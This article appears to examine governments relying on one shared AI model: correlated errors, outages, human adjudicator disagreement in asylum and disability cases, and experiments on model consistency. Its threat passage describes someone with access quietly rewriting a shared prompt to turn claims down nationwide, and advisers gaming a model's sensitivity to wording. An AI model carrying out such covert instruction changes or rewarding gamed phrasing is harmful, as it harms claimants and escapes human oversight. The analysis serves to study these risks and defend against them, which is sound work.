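# Correlated failure and single-point capture in governments that rely on one AI model

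## How one AI model comes to serve many agencies

Government agencies now do a good deal of their reading and writing with large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. A company can train one model and run many identical copies of it, so a tax office, a benefits office and an immigration service may all use the same system without anyone having planned it. If that system is prone to a certain kind of mistake, all three agencies will tend to make it. Whoever controls the system, or the instructions it runs under, also has some control over what all three decide. No government runs on a single model today, so any account of what would happen if one did is conditional, and much of the evidence comes from experiments, older automated systems and failures of ordinary government IT.

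Suppose a man with epilepsy applies for a disability benefit, and eligibility depends on how far his condition limits him in a typical month. His seizures come in clusters. He has none for ten weeks, then six in four days, and then can't safely be left alone for a fortnight. A human official averages the bad weeks over the year and refuses the claim, which is arguably a misreading of the rule. But other officials, including the one who hears his appeal, might read the rule differently, so the mistake stays mostly within one official's caseload and the next claimant with clustered seizures has some chance of a different answer.

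If a copy of a shared model decides the claim, and that model also tends to average good and bad spells, it will refuse the claimant. In the same week, other copies will refuse people with multiple sclerosis or bipolar disorder whose bad spells come and go. If the transport ministry uses the model to decide who gets a free travel pass, it will make the same mistake there, and if the appeals office uses it to check refusals, it will probably agree with them. The model might instead interpret the rule correctly, and then all these people would get the right answer, which would be unlikely in an office of several hundred humans. The shared model therefore isn't obviously worse. But it applies one interpretation everywhere, whether good or bad, and somebody can change that interpretation everywhere at once.

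### The layers between a model and a decision

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ordinary use does not change them, so the model does not learn from one day's claims how to treat the next day's. The vendor, the company that sells access to the model, usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before it sees any case) and filters that block certain requests and answers. All of this runs in a cloud company's data centres. Some governments add a shared platform on top, where staff from many agencies log in to use one or more models.

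The agency then writes its own prompt, such as "assess this claim under the following regulations", and attaches the regulations, its guidance and perhaps some past decisions. The man's file comes last. The model reads all of this as one long text and produces an assessment, which is signed by an official who may or may not have read it closely. The configuration is everything that people can change around the model's fixed weights, including which version of the model is in use.

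| Layer | Who controls it | What one change can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor | Every customer on that version, inside and outside government |
| Vendor's system prompt and filters | The vendor | Every agency on that product |
| Hosting cloud | The cloud company, sometimes also the vendor | Every agency whose model runs there, possibly with models from several vendors |
| Government-wide platform | A central agency or a large department | Every agency on the platform, potentially whichever model its staff pick |
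| Agency's prompt and documents | The agency or its contractor | All of one agency's cases of that kind |
| Signature | The official | One caseload |

According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 federal, state and local bodies in the United States use the company's Claude models. Most single changes would reach fewer than that, because these bodies are unlikely all to run the same version with the same settings. Vendors also make separate editions for large customers. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT for the US military's platform, and a change to the public product would not necessarily affect it.

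The vendor often still controls the lower layers after the sale. Agency officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor continuously supplying capabilities and outputs, although some agencies had bought it as a finished product. The vendor can also deliver new versions through the service. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a single product that already had federal security clearance (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). An agency can reduce this dependence by downloading a model with published weights and running it on its own machines. The vendor then cannot alter the model remotely, but the agency's copy will still have any flaws in the published weights.

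The benefits office can read its own prompt, but it usually can't inspect the weights of a commercial model. Even the vendor has no reliable way to find a tendency like averaging by examining the weights. If the office notices the problem in its decisions, it can add a line to its prompt telling the model how to treat conditions that fluctuate. That line applies only to the benefits office, so the flaw still reaches the travel-pass office and every other agency that uses the model.

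### Kinds of error and kinds of control

Bias is error that pushes decisions in the same direction on average. An office that refuses too many people with epilepsy has a bias against them, whether humans or software make the decisions. The same office can easily have noise as well, which is unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same. For example, two men with identical seizures might get different answers because different officials handled their files.

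Errors are correlated when decisions share a cause, so that a mistake in one means the same mistake is more likely in others. Correlation is easy to confuse with bias, but errors can be correlated without any overall bias. For example, a model might refuse too many claimants with clustered seizures and approve enough extra claimants with steady back pain that its overall refusal rate is correct. An auditor who looked only at the totals would find nothing wrong, even though too many claimants with clustered seizures were being refused at every office. Human errors are correlated too, since officials share training courses, guidance and prejudices. The worry is that a shared model adds a much stronger common cause to these.

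In a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, the same model makes all the decisions of a given kind. Agencies can create one without a central plan if each chooses the most popular product. A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Single-point capture means gaining control of many agencies' decisions by controlling one model, supplier or configuration, which can happen without anything breaking down.

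A shared model can cause trouble across many agencies in three ways. The first is a shared flaw, such as the averaging of seizures. Such a flaw may have been in the weights since training without anyone choosing it, and because it affects only certain types of case, it can persist for a long time before anyone sees a pattern. The second is supplier failure. If the vendor or its cloud host has an outage, suffers a break-in or stops serving the customer, every agency without an alternative is in difficulty at the same time. Past failures of government IT suppliers are the best guide to this risk. The third is a deliberate change of configuration. Someone with access, lawful or not, could add a line telling the model to treat ten weeks without a seizure as evidence of recovery, and by the next morning claims that would have succeeded would be failing across the country. The line could be deleted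 just as quickly, but only if someone with the power to delete it knew it was there.

Outages, shared flaws and changes of instructions need different defences. A second supplier on standby is a good defence against an outage. It helps with a shared flaw only to the extent that the second model lacks the flaw. It may not help at all with a change of instructions, since whoever rewrites the prompt for one model can send the same prompt to the other.

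### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Dawson, Denford and Desouza found in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that US federal agencies' commitments to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, while the contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department held 98.9% of that potential value and 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts. A companion article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), reports that only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contract, up from 17 in 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services, which handles far more individual cases than most agencies, had $138 million in AI contracts.

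Dawson and colleagues find that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate the total value of federal AI contracts, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* describes the long tail of small contracts as a sign that the government is still experimenting. These figures don't measure how concentrated the models are, because the five leading firms are contractors and system builders, and none makes a leading language model. Two agencies with different contractors could easily be using systems built on the same model weights.

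Contract values also barely reflect access that is sold cheaply. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, runs a bulk-purchasing programme called OneGov. Until the end of September 2026, a OneGov deal supplied ChatGPT for $1 per agency, so the total bill would have been $441 if all 441 agencies had signed up. Yet *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted over a million government employees with access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. That count is probably a better guide to how widely government shares a model than the $91.8 billion is.

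The newer OneGov deals charge for use. OpenAI's deal offers half price until the end of 2028 and is open to state and local governments. Anthropic's deal starts in October 2026, offers 40% off and is open to states. Google's earlier offer of Gemini, at $0.47 per agency for a year, ran out in mid-November, and the company extended its deal, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA has invited more AI companies to join and now has AI-specific terms for new contracts. So GSA is not steering agencies towards one vendor, and the federal government currently uses at least three.

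The US General Services Administration (GSA) is steering agencies towards a shared platform. USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025 as a free place for agencies to try out AI models, became a paid service in September 2026. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said agencies benefit because GSA does the buying and testing and they avoid authorisation processes that take months. Without a shared platform, he argued, they end up "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways."

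The complaint about waste is fair, but the agencies' different approaches also help keep one agency's errors from becoming every agency's errors. Twenty agencies that each test a model have twenty chances to notice the seizure problem, but only one if they all rely on GSA's test. That test may well be better than most of the twenty. The 413 agencies with no AI contract of their own seem the most likely to rely on it, since many of them presumably have little capacity to test anything.

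The American military has come closest so far to being a one-model department. The Pentagon opened its platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, which remained the only commercial model there until ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was also due to join, until Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over terms of use. While Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil, the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force all adopted the platform as their preferred AI system.

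By late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day, according to an official in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Another official gave a higher figure in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both amount to more than half the workforce. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and having three vendors is a step towards that. It protects the department against an outage at Google, but much less against a failure of the portal or an instruction that the portal's managers give to all three models.

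Outside the United States, adoption looks more scattered. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* covers 200 uses across 11 functions of government and reports that tools have spread piecemeal, often with no mechanism to steer them across government. Canada, Switzerland and Uruguay have dedicated strategies for AI in government, but most OECD countries cover it in a general national strategy. A European Commission register listed nearly 1,500 public-sector uses in March 2025, and a database for Latin America and the Caribbean listed about 700. The OECD warns that its sample does not generalise, and the data predate most of the American bulk deals, so they probably understate how common language models have since become.

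Published descriptions suggest that little of this use involves adjudication, meaning decisions on individual cases. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent gives the example of filling out travel forms. Nearly half of the OECD cases aim to improve decision-making, forecasting or the interpretation of information, but most of the sample consists of long-standing rules-based systems and some machine learning, with limited use of generative AI. The American figures measure the number of people with access and the value of contracts, not adjudications, so the total of 1.7 million users doesn't show how many officials have handed over their judgment.

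A model that only drafts documents can still influence decisions. An official who reads its two-page summary instead of a 200-page medical file makes the decision herself and signs it. But if the summary leaves out the claimant's seizure diary, she will probably refuse the claim, and officials in other offices will probably do the same if the model leaves seizure diaries out of their summaries too.

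## How much human officials differ on the same case

Another official might have approved the claim of the man whose seizures come in clusters. How often officials disagree on the same case matters a great deal for judging a shared model, because a model that decides uniformly removes that disagreement and any benefits it has.

Researchers measure how much officials differ in two ways. The more direct is to give several officials copies of the same file and compare their decisions. Any difference must come from the officials, but these studies tend to be small because they take up staff time, and people may decide differently when nobody's income depends on the result. The other way is to use real decisions from offices that assign cases at random. Over enough cases, each official there gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a big gap between two officials' approval rates must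 come mostly from the officials. This method can cover millions of decisions, but it compares officials' average approval rates, not their decisions on the same file.

Average approval rates show only the minimum amount of disagreement between judges. If one judge approves 30% of claims and another approves 50% of the same claims, they must disagree about at least 20% of them, and could disagree about as many as 80% if they approve entirely different people. Two judges who each approve 50% might agree on every claim or on none. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* separates inconsistency between judges from indeterminacy (the law allows more than one answer) and from error, and argues that data of this kind support objective but limited conclusions about each. A 20-point gap demonstrates inconsistency, but it demonstrates error only if every claim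 had a single correct answer, and even then it doesn't show which judge was wrong.

### Asylum

Some very wide gaps between officials appear in American asylum cases, where applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, and 133,000 by asylum officers, who hear many claims first. Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. If both judges drew from the same pool, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of Colombian cases. Half of Miami's judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. The study notes that federal judges' prison sentences differed by about 17% in the 1980s, which Congress considered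 large enough to justify sentencing guidelines.

Almost two decades later the gaps were still there. TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses US government records, publishes figures for each immigration judge. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), the grant rates of San Francisco's judges ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years to August 2025, and those of New York's judges from 2.6% to 92.4%. (The San Francisco court has since closed, after the government removed many of its judges, as Rodriguez (2026), in *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges*, reported.)

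TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that judges in different cities are hard to compare because applicants' nationalities and access to lawyers vary from city to city. Comparisons within one court are fairer if the court assigns cases at random, but some judges handle specialised caseloads. The national grant rate also fell a lot during the six-year window, so two judges who sat in different years may have faced different applicants and policies.

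A range also reflects only the two most extreme judges, and larger courts are more likely to have extreme judges. In the 2024 edition, San Francisco had 50 judges and New York had 79. Size can't be the whole explanation, since El Paso and Tucson each had five judges, but El Paso's range was 66 points and Tucson's was 16. Chance can't fully explain the ranges either, because TRAC includes only judges with at least 100 decisions, and luck in which cases a judge gets would rarely move the rate by more than about 10 points in either direction. A narrow range isn't necessarily reassuring. Omaha's three judges were within seven points of each other because all of them denied at least 85% of applicants.

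GAO's *Asylum* (2016) used statistical controls to estimate how much a representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum depended on the judge. The estimated chance varied across judges by 47 percentage points for people who applied on their own initiative and by 57 points for people who applied once they were before an immigration judge. GAO could not control for the merits of each application because the courts' records do not contain them.

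The closest example of two judges deciding the same case is a pair of asylum claims in Bookey and Henderson (2025). Two Guatemalan women who had fled violent former partners applied in San Francisco within months of each other, with similar evidence and the same legal argument. Both judges cited the same precedent. One accepted that "Guatemalan women" were a social group that asylum law could protect, while the other found the group too loosely defined and denied the claim. One pair of cases can't show how common this is, but it does show that judges can disagree about the law as well as about whom to believe.

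### Disability benefits

In the American disability system, a state examiner makes the first decision, and a claimant who is denied can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied 2.2 million first decisions by about 8,700 examiners in 2005 and 2006. Most offices used software that gave each new claim to the next available examiner. The examiners' approval rates had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points, which fell to 6 after the researchers adjusted for differences in caseload.

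Maestas and colleagues estimate that for 60% of first decisions, at least one examiner in the same office would have decided differently. The proportion falls to 23% after appeals and repeat applications, and to 11% if one also leaves out the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners. If the average examiner in each office had made every first decision, only 2% of applicants would have ended up with a different outcome. A model that decided like the average examiner would therefore change far fewer than 60% of outcomes.

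The 2% is probably too low, however, because the calculation assumes that a strict examiner is strict about everything. The researchers found only that examiners who are strict about one kind of impairment tend to be strict about others. An examiner who is hard on back pain and generous on depression can have the same approval rate as a colleague with the opposite habits, so comparing their average approval rates would not show how often they disagree.

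Judges on appeal differ more than examiners do. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) analysed 3.3 million of their decisions from 2007 to 2015 and estimated that a typical claim had a 42% chance of approval with a strict judge (5th percentile) and an 88% chance with a lenient one (95th percentile). Because these percentiles leave out the most extreme judges, a few outliers can't produce the gap. Across the middle half of judges, the gap was 20 points. The data didn't measure how severe a claimant's impairment was, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one judge regularly got much sicker claimants than another.

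### The costs and uses of disagreement

The main objection to this variation is that luck decides why similar cases end differently. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues add that inconsistent decisions are hard to predict, and that law should constrain officials' personal preferences. They mention a man who had survived torture and near-execution. His case went to the judge with the lowest grant rate in her court, and later to the federal appeals court that least often sent asylum cases back for reconsideration. He lost, had to return to Africa and was nearly murdered again. Even so, they do not recommend quotas for judges. They want better training and more independent appeals, and they accept that judgments about whether an applicant is telling the truth will always vary somewhat.

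In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgment as a measurement with the human mind as its instrument, and divide its error into bias and noise, as SuperSummary explains in its guide to the book. The two combine in a simple way. If one squares every error and takes the average, the result is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

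Suppose every claimant is entitled to $400 a month. In one office, half the officials award $300 and half award $500, so the bias is zero, the noise is $100 and the mean squared error is 10,000. In a second office, every official awards $350, so the bias is $50, there is no noise and the mean squared error is 2,500. By this measure the second office is much better, even though it underpays every claimant while the first spends the right amount in total.

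The most common defence of inconsistent decisions, that opposite errors partly offset each other, holds for the budget but not for claimants. A claimant who gets $100 too little gains nothing when a stranger gets $100 too much. The estimates from Maestas and colleagues imply that about 170,000 of the 2.2 million applicants got disability benefits only because of their examiner, and about 340,000 missed out for the same reason. Not all of those decisions were errors, since the rules may allow either answer in a close case, but the extra awards did not help the applicants who were wrongly refused.

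A better defence is that an appeal goes to a different person. This works fairly well in the disability system, where about three-quarters of the refused claimants who appealed eventually won. But about 35% of refused claimants never appealed, and cases that reached a judge took 811 days on average from the start. Appeals work much worse in immigration courts. David Hausman tracked over 2 million cases of immigrants who were not in detention, according to Stanford News (2015). His article *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* reports that harsh judges' deportation orders were no more likely to be overturned than other judges' orders. Harsh judges more often order deportation before the immigrant has found a lawyer. People without lawyers rarely appeal, so those who most needed a second decision-maker seldom reached one.

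Disagreement can also show where a rule is unclear. *Statistical Precedent* (2020) argues that courts could use statistics on past decisions to find likely errors and the areas of law that most need development. The two Guatemalan cases, for example, identify a precise legal question that a higher court could settle. Maestas and colleagues found that claimants with mental impairments were over-represented among those whose outcome depended on the examiner, which suggests that the standard is harder to apply to them.

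Disagreements between officials have to be recorded before anyone can study them. According to Bookey and Henderson, immigration courts' public data give outcomes without reasons, and many judges rule orally, with no transcript unless someone appeals. The Social Security Administration collected better data after it began recording decisions in a structured form. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, describe how the agency used these records to find policies that judges often misapplied and judges with extreme approval rates.

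Extreme approval rates can also expose corruption. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* profiled a disability judge who approved nearly every claim and took a disproportionate number of cases from one attorney. GAO notes that a retired judge later went to prison for a scheme with an attorney that fraudulently obtained benefits for thousands of people. An approval rate near 100% looks suspicious largely because other judges' rates are so much lower.

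### Why officials make the same mistakes

These uses of disagreement do little to help with a mistake that nearly all officials make, and officials' shared training and guidance make such mistakes likely. Officials also pick up habits from colleagues. GAO estimated that a typical disability claim's chance of success varied by 19 percentage points between hearing offices. Local culture may explain part of this variation, although GAO could not rule out differences in the claims themselves. In asylum offices, a supervisor reviews each officer's decision before the applicant receives it, so one supervisor's reading of the law can affect many officers' cases.

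Disability judges are unusually well protected from their superiors. Congress created their role in 1946 partly so that agencies could not dictate the results of hearings, and the Social Security Administration can't tell a judge how to decide a case or give judges performance ratings. Probably the strongest argument for leaving officials some discretion is that a minister who wants different outcomes then has to win over or replace many of them. The drawback is that some officials will be much stricter than others.

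From 2010, the agency introduced new training, feedback on common errors and software that let judges compare their decisions with those of other judges. The approval rate at hearings fell by 22 percentage points from its 2008 peak, and Hoynes and colleagues attribute 28–36% of that fall, or about six to eight points, to these initiatives. Meanwhile, the unadjusted gap between strict and lenient judges stayed at about 55 points, according to GAO, and narrowed only modestly after statistical controls. Judges can evidently disagree a great deal and still all shift in one direction. The initiatives corrected a shared error if the new standard was right, but spread one if it was too strict. The employment evidence doesn't settle which happened, because many people refused under the tighter standard worked more afterwards, but most applicants did not return to work.

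Immigration judges are less insulated. For *Bureaucrats in Robes*, Jain (2020) interviewed twelve former judges and three former supervisors and concluded that immigration courts increasingly resemble a tightly hierarchical bureaucracy. The sample was small and everyone in it had left, but later figures fit the description. In June 2026 judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Many judges had been replaced, but that explains only part of the rise. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from changes in who applied, and some from policy changes, which reached all 130 judges at once.

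## How uniformly one model decides

Copies of one model have no separate careers, colleagues or temperaments, so they ought to disagree far less than immigration judges do. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same case file many times and comparing its answers with those of people who decided that file. Most of these experiments use court cases, because legal scholars had already collected the human answers.

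### Judges and models on the same cases

In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes trial. An army officer had supplied forces that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding their crimes if he hadn't specifically directed his help toward those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported his conviction, and others received one that opposed it. The description of the officer also varied. In one version he expressed regret and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His later attitude should have been irrelevant to the appeal, but the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when he was unrepentant. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

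In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran each of the four combinations of precedent and attitude 25 times. When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs. With the same precedent, only 40% of the judges upheld it when the officer was regretful. The officer's attitude made no significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions. Law students who decided the case in an earlier study also mostly followed the precedent and ignored his attitude.

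GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than those 49 runs suggest. It upheld convictions only 22 percentage points less often when the precedent opposed conviction, so it must still have upheld about three-quarters of them in those cases. Posner and Saran suspect that it generally leans towards upholding verdicts, because appeal courts usually uphold them and the training text probably reflects that. The precedent wasn't binding, so these weren't clear errors, and the judges upheld even more of those convictions.

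The second experiment used a more ordinary problem. A woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that amount at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap, and the judge must choose which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is usually the state where both people lived.

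Klerman and Spamann had given this problem to 61 federal judges, who reached the expected answer 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) on the same materials 200 times. It reached the expected answer every time. They also tested several other models, including GPT-4.1 (released April 2025). The table shows how often each model gave the expected answer.

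| Who decided | Wyoming's rule | South Dakota's standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 | 22 of 48 | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Overall, GPT-4.1 scored about as well as the judges, but it apparently applied the law of the shared home state whatever the governing rule was, so it would have applied the wrong law to every litigant in Wyoming. An audit that only counted how often the damages cap was applied would have missed this, because GPT-4.1 applied the cap in half of its decisions, exactly as often as the law required. The judges' errors would have been easier to spot this way, because the judges applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%. Upgrading a court from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed the outcome of every Wyoming case.

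The broadest comparison is *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which collected about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions across six experiments. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were far less noisy but also much more rigid. When a legal rule conflicted with a fair outcome, people tended to compromise. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The models are therefore consistent under a given instruction, but a short phrase in the prompt can determine whether they give fairness almost no weight or almost all of it.

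Criminal sentencing shows a similar reduction in noise. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The article treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, which is probably too generous, because a model that always gave a typical sentence would do well on this test whether or not typical sentences were right. If nearly all judges are too harsh on one kind of defendant, a model that matches their average will be too harsh as well, with less variation.

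### Why one model can give different answers

Some tests on legal questions seem to show that a single model does not decide uniformly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, cited by Posner and Saran, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even though the researchers used identical wording each time and set the models' randomness to zero.

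The explanation lies in how a language model produces an answer. It calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. Suppose that on a particular file the model will refuse the claim with probability *p*. Two copies that read the same file will then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

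Suppose two copies of a model independently answer yes or no on the same file, each saying yes with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.99, they agree 98% of the time. If *p* is 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the result when two words are almost equally probable. Copies of a model should therefore agree almost always on files where the answer seems clear and much less often on close ones.

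The war-crimes experiment fits this. Posner and Saran repeated their 100 runs using the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable, and 24 outcomes changed. That is close to the 20 or so changes one would expect if the seeds had no effect and GPT-4o decided each appeal again at the same rates. Nearly all of those 20 would come from the appeals where the precedent opposed conviction, because the model upheld almost every conviction in the others.

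This remaining variation between runs has few of the benefits of human disagreement. Posner and Saran compare repeated runs to asking one person the same question several times, rather than asking a varied group. A claimant who appealed to another copy of the model might get a different result in a close case, but that result would come from the same probabilities as the first.

Changes in wording matter more, because they can shift the probabilities themselves. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 models with published weights on 138 insurance disputes. One example comes from a real case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapping the order of two options. Such slight changes could produce very different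 conclusions. The models' answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who judged the same disputes. An earlier test by Choi, which Purushothama and colleagues describe, used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and also found considerable sensitivity to wording.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, changed the facts instead of the question. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the defence lawyer's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This gave them 177,100 versions, which they used to test 16 models. Their measure of inconsistency is

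$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, p_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

where *p<sub>l</sub>* is the share of cases in which the model's judgment changed when detail *l* changed, and *w<sub>l</sub>* gives more weight to details with more usable cases. Some of those changes would presumably have happened if the researchers had simply run the same file twice. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether each detail pushed sentences in one direction, which random variation wouldn't do. They found biases of this kind across the models, especially for demographic details.

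Surprisingly, the less consistent models tended to be less biased. With only 16 models, this is suggestive at best, but it's a reason not to assume that a consistent model is fair. A model that adds two months to the sentence of every defendant without a degree is consistent but biased.

The experiments on judges and the tests of wording are compatible because they vary different things. Posner and Saran repeated the same few files, and copies of a model mostly agree when they receive identical text. But agencies receive files that are worded differently, even if every office uses the same prompt. One claimant with clustered seizures might write "no seizures for ten weeks at a time", while another with the same condition writes "up to six seizures in four days". All the copies may treat the first phrase one way and the second another. The decision then depends less on which official gets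 the file and more on how somebody worded it.

This kind of luck is easier to exploit. Nobody can choose their official in an office that assigns cases at random, but an adviser who has seen a few hundred decisions from one model could learn which phrases tend to succeed, and claimants without an adviser wouldn't know them. Purushothama and colleagues similarly warn that people with an interest in the outcome of a court case could exploit a model's sensitivity to format.

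An agency that edits its prompt to fix one problem could easily create another in cases it hasn't thought to check. In one variation of the war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too. The officer's attitude still made no significant difference, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. In another variation, they asked the model to assess the verdict as a legal scholar and didn't mention sympathy, yet the officer's attitude affected the result.

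Most of the evidence of instability comes from older or smaller models, and newer ones are probably steadier, at least when a question has a clear answer. GPT-5 kept its perfect score when Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to tell it that it was in an experiment and which facts they had varied. But they tested a single problem that GPT-5 evidently found easy, so the result is weak evidence of how steady it would be in close cases.

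### A trial in a benefits office

In government, a model is more likely to draft something for an official than to decide alone. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with the Colorado agency that handles unemployment insurance. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both of them. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted these questions but did not decide whether anyone was eligible. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with published weights, on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

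Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched conditions from week to week. This produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

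The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant. It sped up some quick claims, but on complicated ones the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing. The reviewers had no significant preference between drafts written with and without the tool. Drafts written with it were slightly longer, with an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time.

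Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31% in 90 comparisons. They also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. An evaluation without this second comparison would have made the tool look like a success. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, since the agency didn't pick them at random. They also had no backlog to clear and knew that someone would check their work.

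The evidence that the tool reduced differences between adjudicators is thin. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. When these two worked without it, reviewers rated their drafts well below their colleagues' drafts, and when they used it, the gap disappeared. Magesh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that such tools might help less experienced staff most. But the improvement rests on 96 comparisons that all involve the same two people, whom the researchers grouped by what they said about the tool. The trial also measured the quality of questions, so it can't show whether claimants with similar cases would have received more similar decisions.

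Adjudicators submitted the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost entirely discarded it 1% of the time. They usually edited it, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of excessive reliance on the tool, which seems right for eight willing participants with time to spare. But nearly all the assisted drafts began as the same model's work, and it is harder to notice a question the model left out than to improve a poor one.

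### When consistency is fair

Consistency is at its best under Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. A litigant has no legitimate interest in drawing a judge who overlooks that rule. GPT-5's perfect record there is better than the judges' ten out of thirteen, although the sample of judges is tiny.

South Dakota's standard is harder to score. Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one correct answer, because it lists several factors and even lets a court consider which state has the better law. This affects the comparison because 26 of the judges' 29 departures from the expected answer came in South Dakota cases. The judges did much better than 52% if all 26 were reasonable uses of discretion, but their written explanations suggest that many were not. In 14 of the 26, the judge considered where the two people lived at the time of the trial, although the law requires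 considering where they lived at the time of the accident. So at least half of the apparent uses of discretion involved a misreading. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

Posner thinks judges' willingness to depart from formal law can be a strength, because it lets them avoid results that are unjust or that the public wouldn't accept. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which he pointed out that the models decide like law students and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. But students' inexperience doesn't make them wrong to ignore a defendant's manners when the appeal depends on a point of law.

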